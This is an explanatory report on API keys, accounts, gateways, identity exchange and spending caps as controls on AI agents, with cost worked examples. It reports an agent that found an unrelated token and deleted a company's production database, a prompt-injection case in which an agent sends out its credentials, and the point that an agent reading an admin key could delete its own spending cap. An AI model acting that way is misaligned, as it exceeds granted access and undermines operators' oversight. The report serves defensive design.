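# API Keys, Provider Accounts and Billing as Controls on AI Agents

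## How an agent reaches a hosted model

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out successive actions through tools, such as running a command, searching the web or sending an email. The model usually runs elsewhere, on machines owned or rented by a model provider, a company that answers requests over the internet if they carry a valid credential. The credential is usually an API key, a secret string that identifies an account or project and lets whoever holds it send requests. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests one program may send to another.) The account is the provider's record of a customer, including the customer's keys, permissions, usage and payment details. Keys, accounts and bills exist for ordinary commercial reasons, but whoever administers them can also restrict an agent or cut it off, because the agent cannot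 choose its next action without the model.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) surveyed 30 widely used agent products and found that nearly all of them rely on GPT, Claude or Gemini, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google offer mainly as hosted services. Because the survey selected products for wide use, it provides little evidence about agents that individuals assemble for themselves.

### A call at every step

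*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex CLI, an OpenAI coding agent that runs on the user's machine, works with a model. The program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a request for a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it requests a tool call, the program executes it locally, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model returns a message with no tool call, and a single turn may include hundreds of tool calls.

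An agent therefore needs access to the model throughout its work, unlike a program that checks its software licence once when it starts. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) counted the calls in their own daily use of Codex and of Claude Code, Anthropic's equivalent. Across 43 developers and about 4,300 sessions, they recorded some 357,000 model calls, or roughly 84 per session. Half the sessions had 15 or fewer steps that followed a tool result rather than a user's message, while one session in a hundred had more than 1,100. The developers were systems researchers, so the figures may not apply to agents that answer customers or book travel.

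Each call also tends to be larger than the last. Providers measure text in tokens, which Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren (2026), in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation*, define as the smallest units a model recognises: words, parts of words and punctuation. Codex resends the whole conversation every time, so the total volume grows with the square of the number of steps. Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of context and adds 1,800 at each step, close to the average growth that Zhu and colleagues measured. Its hundredth request holds about 188,000 tokens, but the hundred requests together come to 9.9 million. (When the conversation nears the model's limit, Codex replaces it with a shorter summary and starts accumulating again.)

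### One request, from key to charge

The program puts the agent's context in the body of a web request and the credential in a header. According to Anthropic's *API overview*, the credential can be either an API key or an access token that expires by itself after a short time. Anthropic's servers look up the organisation that owns the credential and the workspace it resolves to, and return both identifiers with the response. Workspaces are subdivisions that customers use to separate projects and control spending. OpenAI similarly attributes usage to an organisation and a project, according to its *API Overview*. If the credential is invalid, Anthropic rejects the request and returns error code 401 to the agent, as listed in its *HTTP errors*.

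A recognised key may still lack permission for the requested model or operation, since customers can restrict what a key allows. The request then fails with code 403. The provider also applies rate limits, which cap the number of requests and tokens per minute. Anthropic doesn't know the exact token count when a request begins, so it estimates the input and corrects the estimate while the request runs. Exceeding a rate limit produces code 429. According to a later version of Anthropic's error list, which also covers payment problems, reaching the monthly spending limit produces the same code. An operator who sees a 429 therefore has to read the accompanying message to learn whether the agent should wait a few seconds or the account has reached its spending limit.

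If the request passes, the provider runs the model and returns the reply with counts of the input and output tokens. It also records each request in its usage log, with the time, key, model and token counts, and sometimes the content. OpenAI assigns each request an identifier and, on most endpoints, logs a second one if the customer supplies it. Its support staff can then check whether and when a request arrived, even if the customer never received an answer.

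Finally, the provider adds the charge to the billing record, a priced summary of the account's usage. This record can be much less detailed than the log behind it. According to Anthropic's *Pricing*, when customers buy the Anthropic-operated version of Claude through Amazon's cloud marketplace, Anthropic converts all their usage into one-cent units and reports these to Amazon every hour. The customer's Amazon bill shows the units as a single line, and the breakdown is available only in Anthropic's console.

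An organisation with several agents can put a gateway between them and the providers. The gateway is a server that holds the provider keys, so the agents never handle them, and applies its own permissions, budgets and logging. Codex needs little more than a change of settings to use one, because the user can configure the address it sends requests to. The provider sees the gateway's key on every request, so it cannot tell the agents apart unless the gateway uses a separate key for each one or passes on some other identifier.

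The key determines what its holder may call, the account identifies the customer, and billing establishes how much the customer has used and who pays. An agent needs both a key that permits the model it requests and an account in good standing, so a failed payment can block the agent even if its key has every permission. The company that runs these controls may not be the one that developed the model. On Amazon Bedrock, for example, Amazon authenticates and invoices customers who use Anthropic's models.

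### What a call costs

Commercial providers charge by the token, with separate rates for input and output, as *ACEM* (2026), a paper on estimating the cost of software agents, explains. For a single call,

C = n_in × p_in + n_out × p_out

where n_in and n_out are the numbers of input and output tokens and p_in and p_out are their prices. In November 2026 Anthropic listed Claude Opus 5.5, a model that it recommends for long-running agents, at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Opus 5.5*, the product page, gives the same figures. A call with 50,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens therefore costs $0.20 + $0.04 = $0.24. An agent that makes 500 such calls spends $120.

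In practice the bill is often lower, because providers discount text that they have processed recently and kept in a cache. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to read this model's cache and $5 per million to write new text into it for five minutes. If 45,000 of the 50,000 input tokens come from the cache and the other 5,000 go into it, the call costs $0.074. The choice of model matters even more:

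| Model and conditions | One call | 500 calls |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5, no caching | $0.006 | $3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, 45,000 tokens from cache | $0.074 | $37 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, no caching | $0.12 | $60 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, no caching | $0.24 | $120 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, no caching | $0.48 | $240 |

The same 500 calls thus cost eighty times as much on the most expensive of these models as on the cheapest, so a key's permissions affect the bill as well as what the agent can do.

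With caching, the price of an agent's input, the number of tokens processed and the use of rate limits may not change together, so a customer who watches only one may miss a change in the others. *FlowPlan* (2026), a paper on cheaper coding agents, points out that caching reduces the price of repeated text but not the number of tokens the model processes. Anthropic's default limits on input tokens per minute count only uncached tokens. The agent in the example above would process 50,000 input tokens per call but use only about 5,000 of its per-minute allowance.

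Zhu and colleagues put the average cost at $0.11 per step and $9.70 per session, based on the list prices of the models they used. The median session cost $0.61, while the most expensive one per cent cost $178 or more each. Repeated context made up about 60 per cent of the total cost, even with the cache discount, and the models' output made up 11 per cent.

It is hard to predict where in this range a task will fall. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on eight models through 500 real software problems, four times each. The agents used about a thousand times as many tokens as ordinary chat about code. On the same problem, the longest run typically used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases runs differed by a factor of 30. Using more tokens did not reliably improve results, and in the runs that used more, agents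 more often opened and edited the same files repeatedly. The researchers also asked the models to predict their own token use. The predictions correlated with actual use at 0.39 at best and were systematically too low, so an operator who wants a firm limit has to impose it from outside the agent, for instance through a spending cap.

### What the provider and the operator each see

The provider sees whatever the agent sends: instructions, tool descriptions, the conversation so far, and the contents of any file or web page the agent has read into it. It also sees the tool calls the model produces. It does not see the machine on which the tools run, the people who may be supervising, or the effects of an action, except to the extent that a later request describes them.

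How much a provider can see of an agent's work depends heavily on who wrote the agent program, and this also limits any attempt to trace an agent's conduct to an account. For *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls from its public API but could not reliably group separate requests into sessions of one agent's work. It could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered took place, and it suspected that many apparent thefts of data were tests. Some agents that seemed to act alone may have had a human reviewer at a later step. With Claude Code, its own product, Anthropic could link the requests and follow whole sessions.

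The operator's position is roughly the reverse. By default, Claude Code and Codex log each session, including the user's messages, every tool call and its result, timestamps and token counts. Zhu and colleagues got their data from these logs. The operator can also inspect the machine, but cannot see the model's internal workings, and both products encrypt the text of its intermediate reasoning. Codex sends that encrypted text back with the next request, and OpenAI's servers decrypt it.

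A provider can see the content of a request without keeping it. Bolin writes that for customers who have opted into Zero Data Retention, OpenAI stores a decryption key but not the data. An investigator who later wanted the content of such a customer's requests would probably have to get it from the operator.

### Rented computers and self-hosted models

Other cloud services that an agent uses work in much the same way. A rented computer also requires a credential and an account, and is usually billed by time. Anthropic's own hosting for agents charges $0.08 for each hour that a session is running, on top of the charge for tokens. In its worked example, a one-hour coding session on Claude Opus 5.5 costs $0.58, of which $0.50 is for tokens.

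More parties are involved when the agent itself runs in the cloud. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cloud operator that hosts the components, the model provider, the agent provider that supplies the program and its prompts, the tool providers, and the user, each of whom controls a different part of the system. The cloud operator has the most privileged access because it controls the host and can read any memory that special hardware does not protect. However, it meters machine hours, not what the agent does during them.

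The checks described above depend on someone else running the model. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained parameters, so anyone with sufficient hardware can run a copy. Switching an agent to such a model can be simple. Codex, according to InfoQ (2026), works with any model behind a compatible interface, including open models on local machines. When an agent runs an open-weight model on its operator's own machines, no provider identifies the customer, refuses requests, counts tokens or sends a bill. The operator may install a gateway and keep logs, but can also switch them off. If the operator rents the machines, the cloud account and its hourly charges remain, but nobody outside meters individual model calls. The agent's tools may also still depend on hosted services, such as a search engine or a payment system, that require their own keys and accounts.

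## What an API key lets an agent do

Anyone who has a copy of an API key can use it until the owner revokes it, according to Defakto's *Tutorial* on connecting programs to Claude. The provider cannot tell from the key whether a request came from the agent the customer intended, another program on the same machine or a stranger with a copy.

Ordinary software also holds keys, but it generally uses them only as its programmers specified. An agent's behaviour also depends on the text it reads. A web page or an email can contain instructions that the model follows as if they came from its user, an attack called prompt injection. Auth0's *API Keys and AI Agents* (2025) describes an agent that summarises a page with hidden instructions and, as a result, sends its own credentials to an outsider. Auth0 sells software for storing credentials, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the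 risk follows from how agents work. An agent that can run commands can usually read the settings files and environment variables where programs keep their keys.

A key can also leak without an attacker. If a command prints the key while the agent is debugging, the output becomes part of the conversation. A program such as Codex then sends the key to the model provider with each later request and saves it in the session log on the user's machine.

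The harm an API key's holder can do depends on the service that issued the key. A key from a model provider lets the holder run models at the account's expense and perhaps read files stored with the provider. A key from a hosting company may let the holder delete a database. A coding agent can often access both kinds of key.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, an American company that makes software for car rental businesses. Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing* reports the account of the founder, Jer Crane. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential mismatch during a routine task and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, PocketOS's hosting provider. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated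 to the task. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and said he had no idea it could also delete volumes. The deletion took nine seconds, as Information Age's *Gone in 9 seconds* also reported.

Railway confirmed the main facts in a post on its blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Abdelwahab wrote that the request carried a valid token, so Railway's API treated it like a request from any other script. The token gave access to everything in the account, across all its workspaces. Railway also offered tokens limited to a single workspace or project, but Abdelwahab conceded that the token creation process did not make the choice obvious.

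More than 30 hours after the deletion, Crane wrote that Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the data, and that the volume's backups were gone too. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site. Railway recovered the database, as Crane confirmed and Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data*. On 1 May, Railway (2026) announced that volumes deleted through its API would be recoverable for 48 hours, as volumes deleted in the web dashboard already were.

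When Crane asked the agent to explain, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, where the company tries out changes. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted. The agent's instructions did prohibit some destructive commands, but they did not prevent this one. A token limited to the staging environment would have prevented it, because Railway would have refused the request. It is less clear that a token for the production project would have helped. Railway's account, workspace and project tokens differ in how much of the account they cover, and Abdelwahab mentions permissions for particular actions only when describing outside apps that a user has authorised.

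### Projects, permissions and model lists

The scope of a credential is the set of models, operations and data that it permits. OpenAI customers can set it partly through projects, according to OpenAI's *Managing projects in the API platform*. Files and conversation threads belong to one project, and a key created in that project cannot access those in another. Fine-tuned models in the default project are an exception. Administrators also choose which models each project may use and set a rate limit for each model. An organisation can create up to 2,000 projects by default, so most could give each agent its own project.

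Within the project, a user's key has full permissions unless its creator selects "Restricted" or "Read Only". Customers can also create a service account, an identity that belongs to a program rather than a person, and its key can read and write everything in the project by default. As with Railway's token, these defaults give more access than most agents need. Braintrust, whose software calls OpenAI's models with a key that the customer supplies, needs permission only to read the list of models and send requests to them. Its instructions also suggest limiting these permissions to particular models.

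OpenAI's *Admin APIs* explains that model restrictions can be either an allowlist or a denylist. An allowlist permits only the models it names, while a denylist permits every model except those it names. Under a denylist, an agent could therefore use a powerful and expensive new model as soon as it became available to the organisation, unless an administrator had added it to the list.

The choice of workspace matters more at Anthropic, whose *Workload Identity Federation* describes access tokens that by default give the same access as an API key for the workspace, although some products use narrower or different scopes.

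An API key's permissions limit what the agent can request from the provider, but not what it does with the responses. An agent whose key allows only one small model and no access to files stored with the provider can still delete files on its own machine, because it does that through a local tool.

### Ten agents on one key, and on ten

Agents that use the same key share its permissions and limits. Auth0 gives the example of a deleted database record where the log shows only "service-api-key-prod", so nobody can tell whose request led to the deletion. OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* recommends a separate identity for each application or workload.

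Suppose a company runs ten agents through a gateway that can restrict the models and cap the spending for each key it issues. Nine agents sort customer emails with Claude Haiku 5.5, and the tenth writes code with Claude Opus 5.5. In a normal month, each agent makes 500 calls of the size priced earlier, without caching. The nine email agents cost $3 each and the coding agent costs $120, for a total of $147.

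If all ten share a key, it has to permit both models, and its monthly cap has to cover all the work. Say the cap is $200. On the first morning of the month, one email agent gets stuck in a loop and starts calling Opus. At $0.24 per call, it can make about 833 calls before it uses up the cap. Zhu and colleagues recorded single coding sessions with more calls than that. All ten agents then stop. The log lists the expensive calls under the shared key, and if the gateway does not record content, the company has to guess which agent made them from times and token counts. The company could revoke the key before the cap is reached, but this would also stop the nine working agents, and each would need a new key to resume.

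Now suppose each agent has its own key. The nine email agents' keys permit only Haiku and have a cap of $5 each, while the coding agent's key has a cap of $150, for a total of $195. The gateway refuses the faulty agent's calls to Opus. If the agent loops on Haiku instead, it can again make about 833 calls, but they cost $5 in total, and the other nine agents keep working.

| | One shared key | Ten keys |
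|---|---|---|
| Models open to an email agent | Haiku 5.5 and Opus 5.5 | Haiku 5.5 |
| Most the faulty agent can spend | $200 | $5 |
| Agents that stop at its cap | 10 | 1 |
| Agents that could have made a logged call | 10 | 1 |
| Agents cut off by revoking its key | 10 | 1 |

Separate keys achieve less if they share the same limits. At OpenAI, the model list, rate limits and spending limit apply to a project, so ten keys in one project share them. To separate the limits, the company would have to create several projects or set limits at its gateway. If all ten keys are in one folder that every agent can read, a misled email agent can also pick up the coding agent's key, much as the PocketOS agent picked up a token meant for another job.

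### Limits on where a key works

A customer can also restrict the network addresses from which a key works. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* describes how a customer can set a list of permitted addresses. Once the list is switched on, OpenAI rejects requests from any other address, even if the key is valid. The list can hold up to 50 addresses or ranges, and a change can take 15 minutes to apply. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list rather than adding to it, so a careless project list can loosen the restriction.

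OpenAI checks the IP address it receives a request from, which a whole office or data centre often shares. Restricting access by address therefore helps when someone copies a key and tries it elsewhere, but it does not separate agents on the same network or stop a misled agent working from a permitted address.

OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* explains that customers can also require a client certificate with each request. Anyone who copies the API key then needs the certificate's private key as well. This adds little protection if the agent can read both keys.

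### Exchanging an identity for a short-lived credential

A static key has no expiry date, so a forgotten copy can cause trouble years later, whereas a short-lived credential stops working after minutes or hours. An agent can obtain a short-lived credential by using an identity it already has. Cloud platforms can identify which program, or workload, is running on which of their machines, and can issue it a signed token recording this. The model provider accepts the token as proof of identity and issues a temporary credential in return.

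At Anthropic, an administrator first registers the platform as a trusted issuer, creates a service account, and writes a rule that states which identity tokens may act as that account. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. The platform gives the workload a signed identity token.
2. The workload sends this to Anthropic and names the rule that it wants to use.
3. Anthropic checks the signature against the platform's public keys and compares the token's contents with the rule.
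4. If they match, Anthropic returns an access token for the service account.
5. The workload uses the access token for its requests and repeats the exchange before it expires.

The rule sets a lifetime L of between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with one hour as the default. Anthropic also considers how long the identity token has left, r, so that access does not last much beyond the identity behind it. The access token's lifetime is

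T = max(60 seconds, min(L, 2r))

If the rule allows an hour but the identity token expires in ten minutes, the access token lasts for 20 minutes.

OpenAI offers a similar exchange. Administrators can attach permissions that further restrict the resulting token, and OpenAI refuses the exchange if more than one of the customer's mappings fits the request. According to OpenAI's guide for AWS users, AWS can supply the identity token once the customer has enabled this for the AWS account. Google Cloud accepts outside identities for its own services. CrewAI, a platform that runs agents for customers, uses this feature to call models on Google's Vertex AI without storing a Google key. Anthropic does the same for Claude Tag, a beta product in which Claude works in Slack channels. The token it presents to Google identifies the individual agent, meaning Claude's identity in one channel, so a customer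 can set different rules for different channels.

Exchanging an identity token for a short-lived credential makes it much less likely that an old credential will turn up in a file and still work. If the PocketOS token had lasted an hour, the agent would most likely have found an expired one. But a short-lived credential can still give broad access, since Anthropic's default scope matches that of a workspace key. A rule that accepts too many identities gives access to workloads that should not have it. An agent that can read its workload's identity token can generally obtain fresh credentials for as long as it runs there, so expiry mainly limits the use of copies elsewhere.

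### Keeping the real key away from the agent

A gateway or a credential broker can keep the provider's key away from the agent altogether. A credential broker is a program that adds the key to a request after the request leaves the agent.

NVIDIA's OpenShell, which runs agents in an isolated environment called a sandbox, supports both approaches. NVIDIA's *What is the best way to manage API keys for AI agents* explains that OpenShell's gateway can store keys and place them in the sandbox as environment variables. This keeps the keys out of commands and policy files, but the agent still has a usable secret, because a program can normally read its own environment variables. For model requests, the agent can instead use an internal address, where a router removes any credential the agent supplied and inserts the real key. The agent therefore cannot use this route with a key it found elsewhere.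 NVIDIA's summary, that agent code never receives the real keys, is accurate only for this second approach.

Brokers can be combined with identity exchange. Aembit sells a broker that intercepts a workload's request to OpenAI, obtains a short-lived token and adds it to the request, without any change to the workload's code. Auth0's Token Vault is a partial version. It stores long-lived tokens from users who have granted access to services such as Google Calendar, and gives the application a temporary token when it needs to make a call. The application still holds a working secret, but with only the permissions a particular user has approved.

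The designs differ in what a successful prompt injection can achieve. If the agent has a static key, an attacker who obtains it can use it from anywhere until someone notices, unless network restrictions apply. An attacker who obtains a short-lived token can use it only until it expires. With a broker, the agent has no provider key, so the attacker has to work through the agent while it is running, and the broker limits and logs the requests.

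However, a broker only keeps a key secret. If a broker had held the PocketOS token and added it to every request for Railway, Railway would still have deleted the volume. The broker also needs rules about which operations it will forward. It also stores many secrets in one place, which makes it a valuable target. *Incident Report* (Cooper, Saraceno and colleagues, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, an intruder at Railway obtained and decrypted stored customer variables from up to 1.85 per cent of workspaces.

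### A gateway at a Dutch university

Fontys ICT, part of a Dutch university of applied sciences, piloted a gateway for six months with 300 students and staff. Huijts and Suilen (2025) explain in *Institutional AI Sovereignty Through Gateway Architecture* that students had been choosing providers for their free allowances, and staff had been paying for subscriptions on personal cards. The institution could not see its total spending or where its data went.

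Most people used the pilot through a chat page, logging in with their university accounts. The page sent requests through Portkey, a commercial gateway connected to Microsoft's Azure, Anthropic and other providers. It used a master key with a capped budget. For projects that needed direct access, the technical team issued separate gateway keys, each with its own permissions, routing rules and spending limit. Users never received the providers' keys. The gateway recorded each call under the right user or group but did not log its content.

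It also hid some models until the team approved a user. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, required explicit permission because it was expensive and ran only in the United States. Applicants for a direct key had to show that they had first experimented with models on their own computers, describe the project and estimate their usage. Students also needed a supervisor's support. The team typically approved suitable requests within one or two working days. It turned down some requests, and one for GPT-5 came with no plan.

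Huijts and Suilen, who built the system, report that it ran reliably and had no privacy incidents. The pilot served people and student projects rather than agents working alone, so it offers little evidence of how the gateway would perform with a misled agent. The pilot does show that a small team can issue separate, limited keys to many projects. Deciding who should get what was harder. Reviewers applied different standards, and there was little record of their decisions beyond emails. Huijts and Suilen recommend documented criteria and a designated AI officer before the system expands.

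### Traffic that bypasses the gateway

A gateway controls only the requests that pass through it. Huijts and Suilen write that even technically skilled users could not get around the restrictions on models, which is plausible for the institution's own keys. But a student with a personal account could still call the same model directly from a laptop, and so could an agent that found another key.

To close this gap, the operator can block direct connections from the agent's machine to model providers, so that the agent can reach them only through the gateway. This stops the agent from using another account's key. The operator can also restrict the gateway's provider key to requests from the gateway's address, which stops anyone from using that key elsewhere. The address restriction is not enough by itself, because an allowlist on one account doesn't restrict keys from another.

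Leftover credentials can undermine a careful setup by accident. Anthropic's software libraries check for an API key before they try identity exchange, so a workload will silently keep using an old key that is still in its environment. Codex does the reverse and uses identity exchange first once the settings for it are present. Anthropic advises customers who are moving to identity exchange to check which credential is in use, remove the old key from every place that supplies it, and then revoke it.

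The search also has to cover credentials for services other than the model. The PocketOS agent sent its deletion request straight to Railway, so a model gateway would have carried the model's decision to delete the volume but not the request itself. Abdelwahab recommends that agents connect through a Railway server with short-lived tokens, a fixed set of tools and access only to the projects the user selects. His claim that an agent cannot go rogue there is too strong, because an agent can misuse a tool it is allowed to use. The server also doesn't help if the agent can still reach Railway's ordinary API and finds a working token in a file.

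## How spending limits work and where they fail

A key's permissions determine which calls an agent may make, but not how many, so an agent restricted to one model can still call it all night. Providers and gateways offer several controls on volume and cost. Customers tend to call all of them limits, although some only notify someone and don't stop the agent.

### What happens at each limit

When an agent reaches a rate limit, the provider refuses further requests until some of the per-minute allowance returns, so the agent waits and then continues. A quota works the same way over a longer period, such as a day. Neither measures spending, so at the prices and call sizes used earlier, a quota of 1,000 requests a day permits $6 of calls to Claude Haiku 5.5 or $480 of calls to Claude Fable 5.2.

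With prepaid credit, the customer pays first and the provider deducts each charge from the balance. According to Google's *Billing*, a guide to paying for its Gemini models, every key in every project on the billing account stops working when the balance reaches zero. Google also recommends auto-reload, which buys more credit whenever the balance runs low. With auto-reload on, a runaway agent can trigger repeated purchases unless the customer has also set a monthly maximum on them.

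An alert sends a message when spending reaches a set amount, while a spending cap makes the provider refuse requests. The two can look similar in the settings. According to OpenAI's *Spend limits*, a customer who enters a monthly limit must also turn on "Enforce a hard limit" to make requests fail when spending reaches it.

| Control | What happens when an agent reaches it | When requests work again |
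|---|---|---|
| Rate limit | The provider refuses requests | Within seconds or minutes |
| Quota | The provider refuses requests | In the next period, such as the next day |
| Prepaid credit | The provider refuses requests | After a manual or automatic purchase |
| Alert | The provider sends a message | Requests never stop |
| Spending cap | The provider refuses requests | In the next period, or when someone raises or lifts the cap |

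OpenAI uses different error codes for a project's hard limit, an organisation's hard limit, a limit assigned by OpenAI, and exhausted credit. It warns that retrying does not help with any of them, so an agent program that treats every refusal as a rate limit may retry for days without getting anything done.

### Reserving the cost before the call

The simplest way to enforce a cap is to compare the account's spending with its budget before each call and refuse the call if the budget is gone. But the price of a call depends partly on the length of the answer, which nobody knows until the model has finished. An account with one cent left would pass the check and might then be charged 36 cents.

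A stricter method, reserve-and-settle, works like the deposit that a hotel blocks on a guest's card. The provider or gateway sets aside the most that the call could cost,

R = n_in × p_in + m_out × p_out

where m_out is the longest answer that the request allows, and the other terms are those of the cost formula given earlier. The procedure has three steps:

1. Count the input tokens and calculate R.
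2. Admit the call only if spent + reserved + R ≤ budget, and add R to the reserved total in the same step.
3. When the answer is complete, add the true cost to the amount spent and subtract R from the reserved total.

If input tokens cost $4 per million and output tokens cost $20 per million, the gateway reserves $0.20 + $0.16 = $0.36 for a call with 50,000 input tokens and at most 8,000 output tokens. Suppose an account has a budget of $10, has spent $9.30 and has one such call running. A second identical call would bring the total to $10.02, so the gateway refuses it. The first call then ends after 2,000 output tokens and costs $0.24. The account has now spent $9.54 and has nothing reserved, so the gateway will accept the second call if the agent tries again.

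The budget holds only if no call can cost more than its reservation. At Anthropic's cache-writing price of $5 per million tokens, the same call could cost $0.41 if all its input went into the cache, so the gateway should reserve at the highest price that might apply. If the operator sets m_out to 64,000 tokens, the gateway reserves $1.48 for a call that may cost only $0.24, and may meanwhile reject other calls that the budget could have covered. A lower m_out avoids this but may cut off a long answer.

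### Calls that run in parallel

The second step has to check the budget and record the reservation in one indivisible operation, because agents often send several requests at once. Suppose an account has $0.36 left and 20 of these calls arrive together. If the gateway checks all 20 before it records any, each one appears to fit. Together they can cost up to $7.20, so the account can overspend by up to $6.84.

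Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells a gateway that records the cost of each request only after the request finishes. Cloudflare's *Spend limits* explains that a burst of simultaneous requests can therefore briefly exceed the budget.

A limit on simultaneous requests also limits how far spending can exceed a budget. LLM Gateway's *Concurrent Request Limits and Overload Protection* describes a limit where each request occupies a slot until its response ends. Customers on the lowest pay-as-you-go tier have 100 slots. If each call costs $0.36 and the gateway records that cost as the slot becomes free, at most 100 calls can get through when only $0.36 of the budget is left, so the overspend cannot exceed $35.64.

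### The Gemini bill of February 2026

A cap also needs an up-to-date total. If the provider adds up charges some time after the calls, spending continues in the meantime:

overspend ≈ spending rate × delay

In February 2026 someone used an apparently stolen key to run Gemini models on the account of a three-person software company in Mexico. Tom's Hardware's *Gemini API key thief racks up $82,314 in charges*, which relies on a developer's Reddit posts, reports that the company usually spent $180 a month and incurred charges of $82,314.44 in 48 hours, or about $1,715 an hour. At that rate, a cap with a ten-minute delay would have allowed about $286 in charges beyond the budget, and a cap with an eight-hour delay about $13,700. The same formula applies to alerts, where the delay includes the time until someone reads the message and acts. An alert sent at midnight and acted on at 8 a.m. would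 also have allowed about $13,700 in charges.

These figures assume a steady rate, and other accounts have lost money faster. A customer reported in a forum post, *~$6,000 in unauthorized Gemini API charges from a Vite-built client bundle* (2026), charges of about $6,000 within 40 minutes, or about $9,000 an hour. At that rate, a ten-minute delay costs about $1,500.

The usual advice is to set the cap a little below the real budget. VibeCodeHQ's *Google Gemini API Now Has Spend Caps*, a post on a developer blog, suggests $90 for a budget of $100. The $10 margin is enough for a forgotten test script, but an account spending $1,715 an hour would use it up in 21 seconds. A rate limit helps more at that speed because it restricts how fast the account can spend. If the provider allows ten calls a minute and each costs at most $0.36, a ten-minute delay costs at most $36.

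Tom's Hardware reported that, at the time of the theft, Google offered quotas on requests per minute or per day in AI Studio, its site for developers who use Gemini, and budget alerts in Google Cloud, its general cloud service. The developer argued that Google should have frozen the account when spending jumped and should offer a spending cap for each API. A Google representative replied that customers are responsible for securing their own credentials. *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000* reported that Google had not offered to reduce the charge. No later report of a waiver seems to exist.

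### What Google has changed

On 16 March 2026, *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* (Stephen and Babar, 2026) announced monthly spending caps for individual projects in AI Studio. The caps have a delay of about ten minutes, and the customer pays for any spending above the cap. Later that month, Google began moving new AI Studio customers to prepaid credit. Prepayment limits a loss to the balance, any automatic purchases, and any charges Google deducts after the balance runs out. Those late charges make the balance negative, and Google takes the difference out of the next purchase.

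Google also set a monthly maximum for each billing account of $250, $2,000, or between $20,000 and $100,000 or more, depending on the account's tier. Google raises these maximums automatically, so they protect customers less than they appear to. *Google users fight for refunds as unauthorized API usage bills soar* (Johnson, 2026) describes a customer who thought he could not lose more than $250. Google can raise that limit to as much as $100,000 once an account is a month old and has spent $1,000 in total. Google says spending on any Google Cloud product counts toward that total, so a customer who has paid for Google Maps for years can reach the top tier without using Gemini.

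Johnson also interviewed Rod Danan, whose company used Google Maps and had never paid more than $50 a month. After a first alert about a $3,000 charge, he found the source and shut it off in minutes, but by then Google had charged his card $10,138. Google reimbursed Danan and another customer after the article appeared, but kept the automatic increases, which do not change the project caps that customers set.

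Tom's Hardware reported a case that is harder to explain, an $18,000 bill on an account with a $7 budget and a $1,400 spending cap. A ten-minute delay in enforcing the cap would account for the excess only if the attacker spent about $100,000 an hour. Google may have raised the cap automatically, or the cap may have failed in some other way.

In June, Google's documentation added spending-based rate limits that depend on the account's billing history (Tech Dev Notes, *Gemini API documentation updates*, 2026). In July, *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) announced a public preview of spending caps that take effect "within minutes" for four Google Cloud services, including Gemini. Google Cloud enforces these caps on estimated costs because actual costs can take more than 24 hours to appear (Google Cloud, *Manage spend cap budgets*). At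 the rate of the February theft, a 24-hour delay would have cost about $41,000.

### The caps on offer in late 2026

| Cap | What it covers | Documented delay |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI hard limit | An organisation or one project, monthly | "Not instantaneous", with no figure |
| Google AI Studio project cap | Gemini use in one project, monthly | About 10 minutes |
| Google Cloud spend cap | One service in one project, monthly | "Within minutes" |
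| Cloudflare gateway budget | Any combination of models, providers and labels; daily, weekly or monthly | Until running requests finish and the total catches up |

Anthropic also lets customers set monthly limits in its console, according to VibeCodeHQ.

Google warns that long-running work, including agent sessions, may exceed the project cap in AI Studio. In Google Cloud, requests already in progress when the cap takes effect still finish, and the customer pays for them. If an administrator lifts a Google Cloud cap to restore service without also raising the amount, the cap does not take effect again that month, even if the cause of the overspending has not been fixed.

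OpenAI has changed whether its project spending limits block requests. When it introduced the limits, it told customers that it would reject requests beyond them. Willison, in *OpenAI*, a note on his blog, thought he could now publish a demo without risking bankruptcy. Later, a customer set a $1 limit on a test project and exceeded it. OpenAI's support staff then told the customer that project limits were no longer hard, according to the forum thread *Project limits not being respected*. Torii, a software vendor, writes that OpenAI restored hard caps on 22 July 2026. In the interim, customers who relied on an old cap may have had only an alert. Customers can check inexpensively whether a limit blocks requests by setting a small one on a test project and trying to exceed it.

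A cap also gives no protection against people or programs that can change it. According to OpenAI's *Spend Limit*, the holder of an administrator key can delete the organisation's hard limit with a single request. An agent that can read such a key can therefore remove its own cap.

### Budgets for agents, teams and organisations

A provider can count only its own charges, as Torii points out. A company with a $500 cap at each of three providers can therefore spend $1,500. A gateway can apply one budget to all three if all the traffic goes through it.

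Cloudflare added such budgets to its gateway in June 2026. Cloudflare's *Control AI costs with spend limits* (2026) gives examples of $200 a day for each user, $10,000 a day for the whole gateway, and $50 a day for each user of a particular model. Customers can also label requests, for example with the agent's name, and set a separate budget for each value of a label. Before forwarding a request, the gateway checks every budget that applies and refuses the request if any is used up. The gateway estimates spending from token counts and list prices. For requests made with the customer's own provider keys, the budgets cover only models whose prices Cloudflare knows.

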